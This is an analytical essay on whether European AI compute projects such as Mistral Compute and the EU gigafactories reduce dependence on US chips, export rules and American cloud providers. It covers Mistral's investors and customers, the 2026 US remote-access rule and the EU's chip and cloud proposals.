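**Software.** Programs use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a set of programming tools that works only with Nvidia hardware. Developers can move a model to AMD chips, but they have to rewrite and retune the parts that make it fast. Mistral uses Slurm, an open-source scheduler, to share the machines among users. Nvidia bought the company behind Slurm in December 2025, but anyone may still use and change the existing code.

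Mistral has gained most in the operation layer. Its engineers run the service, and customers can encrypt stored data with their own keys. Customers can also choose to have their requests processed in Europe, although Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) allows for limited transfers to subcontractors elsewhere. Mistral bought Koyeb, a Paris cloud start-up, in February 2026 to strengthen this side of the business. It had planned to work with Fluidstack, a British company that has since become American and shifted its investment from France to the United States.

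For many of its models, Mistral publishes the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. A customer who has downloaded them can run the model anywhere without Mistral's continued permission. Most of Mistral's customers already run its models in their own data centres or clouds, so they had this form of independence before Mistral Compute existed. Mistral Compute also supports GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Dastin reports in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that technological independence became a more urgent issue in Europe after a US decision in June 2026 paused foreign access to two of Anthropic's models.

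### The investors and the large customers

The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, led a €1.7 billion investment in Mistral in September 2025. The seven banks behind the March 2026 loan were Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole, HSBC, La Banque Postale, Natixis and Japan's MUFG. In September 2026 Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung, the American investor PSG Equity and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund led that round (Landauro and Howcroft, in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*). Nvidia took part as an existing shareholder, so it profits both from selling chips to Mistral and from any rise in Mistral's value.

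The most awkward contract for the claim of European independence came in July 2026. Under the deal, worth several billion dollars, Mistral adds the Vera Rubin chips and Microsoft commits to use part of the capacity (Microsoft and Mistral, 2026). News reports said more loosely that Microsoft would "fund" Mistral's expansion. Microsoft took no new stake, and *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects this with earlier EU antitrust scrutiny of the two companies.

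Microsoft can then offer Mistral's French data centres to customers of its Azure cloud. This is close to the role that the gigafactory tender allows for American hyperscalers, and it has the same advantage and drawback.

In August, five European customers signed up for Mistral's "European Compute Units": ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. The units commit them to buy computing time for about five years, with no early exit, at sites that Mistral mostly hasn't built yet. Mistral can show these commitments to lenders, while the customers bear some of the risk of delay.

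Stanciuc points out that an order from ASML, already a major shareholder, is weaker evidence of demand than one from an outsider. The same applies to CMA CGM, which invested in Mistral in 2023, and to the French state, which lends to Mistral and invests in it through Bpifrance, and now buys from it through Caisse des Dépôts. Amadeus's commitment looks like better evidence, but Mistral did not publish the size of any customer's commitment.

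### Huang, Mensch and the argument over independence

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that AI is becoming basic infrastructure, like electricity, which "every country, every society" will use (Caulfield, in *NVIDIA CEO Drops the Blueprint for Europe’s AI Boom*). He concludes that countries should build their own. That conclusion needs more support than he gives it, since many countries import electricity and nearly all use foreign clouds. A good reason to build at home is that a foreign government or company might cut off access. But the same risk applies to the chips, which Europe would still buy from Nvidia under Huang's programme.

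Nvidia has a commercial interest in European sovereign AI projects. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Expands AI Dominance in Europe* (2025) links the company's European push to its lost sales in China. Nvidia also gains from having more buyers like Mistral, which doesn't design its own AI chips as Google, Amazon and Microsoft do. This commercial interest doesn't make Huang wrong about Europe's shortage of compute.

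Gear Live (2026) reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wants the company to stop renting its compute, and quotes President Macron describing the September investment as a "third way in AI". Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* defines sovereignty more narrowly, as control over data, models, private and predictable compute, and the systems a customer puts into use. A data centre full of American chips can meet that definition, but not the standard set by Olivier Sichel, the head of Caisse des Dépôts, who endorsed Mistral's August plan by saying that "innovating without relying on foreign actors is an imperative for Europe".

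Critics focus on what the definition omits. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) notes that Microsoft now uses Mistral's infrastructure and that the critical chips still come from an American supplier. A stronger criticism is that such projects deepen Europe's reliance on Nvidia.

Whether these projects increase a customer's reliance on Nvidia depends on what the customer would otherwise have used. A French bank that moves from Nvidia chips at Microsoft to Nvidia chips at Mistral is no more dependent on Nvidia than before, and it no longer needs an American company to run its systems, which is a real gain. A bank that would otherwise have rented Google's own chips becomes more dependent on Nvidia, as does a manufacturer that builds its processes around Nvidia's Omniverse software.

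The reliance also grows as Mistral plans more capacity. If Nvidia stopped selling to it, Mistral could keep running its installed machines for years, but it would have no ready source for most of the chips it needs to reach 1,000 MW.

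## Which forms of dependence on US policy European compute removes

### The argument for sovereign compute

The case for building European compute has three premises:

1. Europe's companies and public services will rely on AI, which needs large amounts of compute.
2. Washington can restrict foreigners' access to American technology by changing a rule.
3. Washington would find it harder to cut off computing sites that Europeans own and run in Europe.

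Von der Leyen argues that Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technologies behind its hospitals and energy grids (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). Virkkunen calls access to computing power on the scale of the gigafactories "a strategic necessity for Europe" (McNeil, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026).

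The second premise is well supported. The US draft of early 2026 would have required permission for nearly all exports of AI chips. The rule that replaced the tiers in November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lets the Commerce Secretary extend its new licence requirement from five countries to others, after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The US could therefore restrict an EU state without creating a new system of tiers.

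The third premise is harder to judge as a whole because US law applies differently to a site's chips, operator and customers, and to the models it runs.

### Installed chips and future deliveries

Installed chips can keep serving ordinary European customers without a further licence. If BIS began requiring licences for chip exports to France, Mistral's 18,000 Nvidia systems could continue running.

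The chips' owner still could not sell them freely, because the foreign direct product rule applies again each time they cross a border or change hands. A French company would need a US licence to sell used H100s to a buyer in Brazil, or to a Chinese-owned company in Germany. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS confirmed in May 2026 guidance that the licence requirement depends on where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, wherever the buyer is.

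New deliveries are much more exposed. Suppose a gigafactory has reached its full size of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the world's largest cluster has a million, and BIS then stops all further sales to the EU. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the performance of leading clusters doubled every nine months. Growth may since have slowed, because power, capital and data are replacing chip supply as the main limits, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The table therefore also includes a doubling time of 18 months.

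| Time since deliveries stopped | Site's size relative to the largest cluster, if clusters double every 9 months | If they double every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 year | 4% | 6.3% |
| 2 years | 1.6% | 4% |
| 3 years | 0.6% | 2.5% |

The site would fall to about a sixth of its original relative size in two years, by Epoch AI's estimate. Some of its chips would also fail, and it would have no legal source of replacements.

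The site would still be useful, though. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That is a factor of eight over two years, so if its users learned of the new methods, the frozen site could then train a model that would have taken 800,000 H100-equivalents at the start. A company trying to compete with the leading American developers would notice the freeze within a year, while a hospital or tax office might hardly notice it.

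If deliveries stopped after the first phase, the EU programme's seven gigafactories would have 37% of their planned capacity.

### Operation, data and sanctions

European ownership matters most for who can read the data and who can shut down the service. Under the CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, American authorities can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is on a server in Frankfurt. According to a Commission report that McNeil quotes, the five largest cloud providers in the EU are all American, and this dependence will "continue to expose data to third-country access" and could interrupt services.

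If a purely European company runs the site, US investigators would normally have to request the data through European authorities. A European company with offices or substantial business in the United States offers weaker protection, since US courts may have jurisdiction over it. Customers who encrypt their data and keep the keys are safer with either kind of provider, but the machine usually has to decrypt the data to run an AI model on it.

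Sanctions work similarly, in that American companies must stop serving people and organisations that Washington sanctions. In 2025 Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, lost his Microsoft email account after the US government sanctioned him, although Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself. A European operator would not ordinarily have had to cut him off, but it might have done so to protect its access to American banks and suppliers. If it refused, BIS could punish it by blocking its purchases of new chips.

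This protection does not cover every service run from a European data centre. If an American hyperscaler rents part of a gigafactory as an anchor customer, its duties under US law still apply to the services it sells from there.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

For years US law restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies but let those companies rent the same chips abroad. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces the rental exception to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that cloud computing capacity was not subject to the export rules. BIS sharply narrowed that exception on 19 November 2026.

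The new rule applies to data centres "wherever located", including those in the EU. It requires a US licence for advanced chips if the exporter or owner knows the chips will provide significant compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for significant compute at 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s, or less than 1% of a full-size large gigafactory. Sites that share work across a network count together towards that threshold.

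The licence requirement can also apply years after delivery. If a European data centre starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence from BIS, even if it bought the chips without one. Operators that already provided such services when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos on a social network.

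The rule could affect companies that few Europeans think of as foreign. Volvo Cars is based in Gothenburg, but the Chinese group Geely owns most of it. A Swedish gigafactory that rented Volvo 1,000 H100s to develop driving software would apparently need permission from the US government, even if Europeans owned the site and had paid for it.

The effect on many Chinese customers will be small, because the gigafactory tender already requires operators to screen users and European authorities might refuse the same companies. If European authorities approve a customer and BIS does not, the operator would have to drop the customer or risk its supply of chips. Its government could not easily protect it, since BIS says that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

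### When Washington withholds a model

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to AI models directly. Woodward and Rogoyski write that on 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, including European companies that used them through cloud platforms. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

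More European data centres would not have let those companies keep using Fable, because Anthropic does not release the model's weights and nobody can run a model without them. Compute helps in such a case only if Europe has another capable model to run, either a European one or one with openly published weights.

The best open models come from China. In July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. British and American government evaluators found it well behind the leading closed models at hacking, a skill that also matters for defending networks. It achieved the most serious kind of break-in in none of the 41 test tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20. The gap between open and closed models is narrower for general office work and programming.

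Running such a model takes little hardware. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which fit in the memory of 35 H100s. A government would need many copies to serve all its staff, but Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national fallback for sensitive work would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. For this form of dependence, the strongest case for compute therefore supports sites much smaller than the gigafactories. The gigafactories matter if Europe also wants to train leading models of its own.

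It is no longer clear that the Commission wants Europe to develop frontier AI itself. In her annual speech in September 2026, von der Leyen said that "we do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to gain the most from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*, call this a major shift from 2025. If European developers stay behind the leaders, European users of the best models will stay exposed to orders like the one in June. Open models carry political risks too, since Beijing could stop the publication of Chinese ones and Washington has considered restricting them, although copies that European operators have already downloaded would still work.

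### Chip purchases, letters of intent and Pax Silica

The EU has also tried to secure its chip supply by negotiation. In a joint statement on trade with the United States in August 2025, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. At the price Mistral paid in March 2026, $40 billion would buy about 665,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. The seven gigafactories would need roughly 240,000, costing about $14 billion, to reach their minimum full size, so other buyers would have to spend most of that money. The Commission cannot order companies to make these purchases.

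In the joint statement, the United States promised only to try to facilitate exports of advanced chips, once the EU had adopted security requirements in line with American ones. According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*, the Commission reads this as a guarantee of access, which is generous. The Commission also told member states in June 2026 that it would seek confirmation of the American commitment, which suggests that it did not consider the matter settled.

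As a follow-up to the trade deal, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) describes their purpose as "seamless access" to hardware for the gigafactory consortia. The letters may help the consortia if suppliers must choose between customers in a shortage, but they cannot protect them from a US export ban, which the three companies would have to obey.

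On 25 June 2026 the Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU. The United States had launched the initiative in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for AI chips, critical minerals and related technology among its partners. Greece, Finland and Sweden had already joined separately. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents international cooperation as contributing to the EU's technological sovereignty.

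France was the most sceptical member state. It described Pax Silica as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*, and thought it contradicted the sovereignty measures the Commission had proposed weeks earlier. Some governments also feared that Washington would use the initiative to divide the member states. The Commission replied that the declaration was "not legally binding" and did not affect the EU's regulatory autonomy or the rules on export controls.

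The reply answers the legal objection but also shows how little the EU gained, because a non-binding declaration does not oblige the United States to sell chips. France was more broadly concerned about who sets the terms for the technology Europe uses, and even a non-binding declaration can influence that if companies and officials start to plan around it.

Europe has one bargaining asset in the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses to print the most advanced chips. The United States therefore depends on European technology too, but this would be hard to use as a threat. Stopping shipments would hurt TSMC, which also makes the chips that Europe wants, and the machines already in its factories would keep working for some time. The Dutch government, which issues the export licences, would bear much of the burden. ASML also relies on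 American components, and *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended BIS's foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment. Dependence on ASML gives Washington a reason to avoid an open conflict with Europe, but it would probably not deter a narrower measure, such as a licence requirement for very large orders.

### European chips and the June 2026 proposals

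Replacing Nvidia's chips with European ones would address the supply problem more directly, but Europe's chip design industry is very small. In November 2026 the EU launched a €525 million initiative for chip design start-ups, in a segment where European firms earn less than 1% of global revenue, according to Euronews' *EU bets €525 million on home-grown chip designers* (2026). The same sum would buy about 10,000 Nvidia GB300s. The gigafactories could be early customers for some of these companies, since consortia may reserve part of their hardware purchases for European start-ups.

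Even a successful European chip design might not escape US law, because the foreign direct product rule depends on how a chip is made as well as who designed it. If a Dutch or French company designed a chip as powerful as the H100 and had TSMC make it with American software and equipment, BIS could probably claim jurisdiction over it. The design would still reduce Europe's dependence on Nvidia's prices and software. Full legal independence would also require advanced factories that don't use controlled American technology, and no European company is close to having one.

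Two legislative proposals that the Commission made on 3 June 2026 address parts of this problem:

- **Chips Act 2.0** would support advanced chip design and manufacturing in Europe. Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026) notes that it would also limit permit procedures to 12 months.
- **The Cloud and AI Development Act** would make it easier to build data centres and create a single EU framework for judging how sovereign a cloud or AI service is, as the European Commission's *Strengthening Europe’s tech sovereignty* (2026) explains. The Commission hopes to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

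Neither can take effect until the European Parliament and the Council agree on a text. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that the package's headline figures, including €120 billion for semiconductors, are mostly targets for money the Commission hopes to mobilise.

The cloud proposal could have an effect sooner than the chip proposal, because public bodies can change cloud provider faster than anyone can build a chip industry. AK EUROPA, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, reports that two members of the European Parliament reacted differently: the Social Democrat Elisabeth Grossmann welcomed the proposal's preference for European cloud services in sensitive public contracts, while the Green Alexandra Geese complained that the package lacked clear guidelines for European solutions in public tenders.

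### Do such programmes weaken US control over advanced chips?

European compute weakens dependence on US policy in one respect, by moving control over daily use to Europe. Once a French ministry moves its work from an American cloud to a French one, the US government can no longer interrupt the service simply by giving an order to Microsoft or Amazon. It would have to act against the French operator, which would be slower and more conspicuous.

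European compute can also add to dependence on US policy, because every new site filled with Nvidia chips needs American replacements and has to follow American rules about Chinese customers. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reached a similar conclusion about national AI projects worldwide. It found that building national data centres to escape American clouds mostly moves the exposure to another layer of American technology.

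A larger European market gives Nvidia a stronger commercial reason to oppose restrictions, and lobbying by American companies helped defeat the 2025 tiers. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department overrode Anthropic's commercial interest in keeping its foreign customers. Europe's protection is therefore greatest just after a delivery, when the chips are new and the next order is years away, and it shrinks as the chips age.
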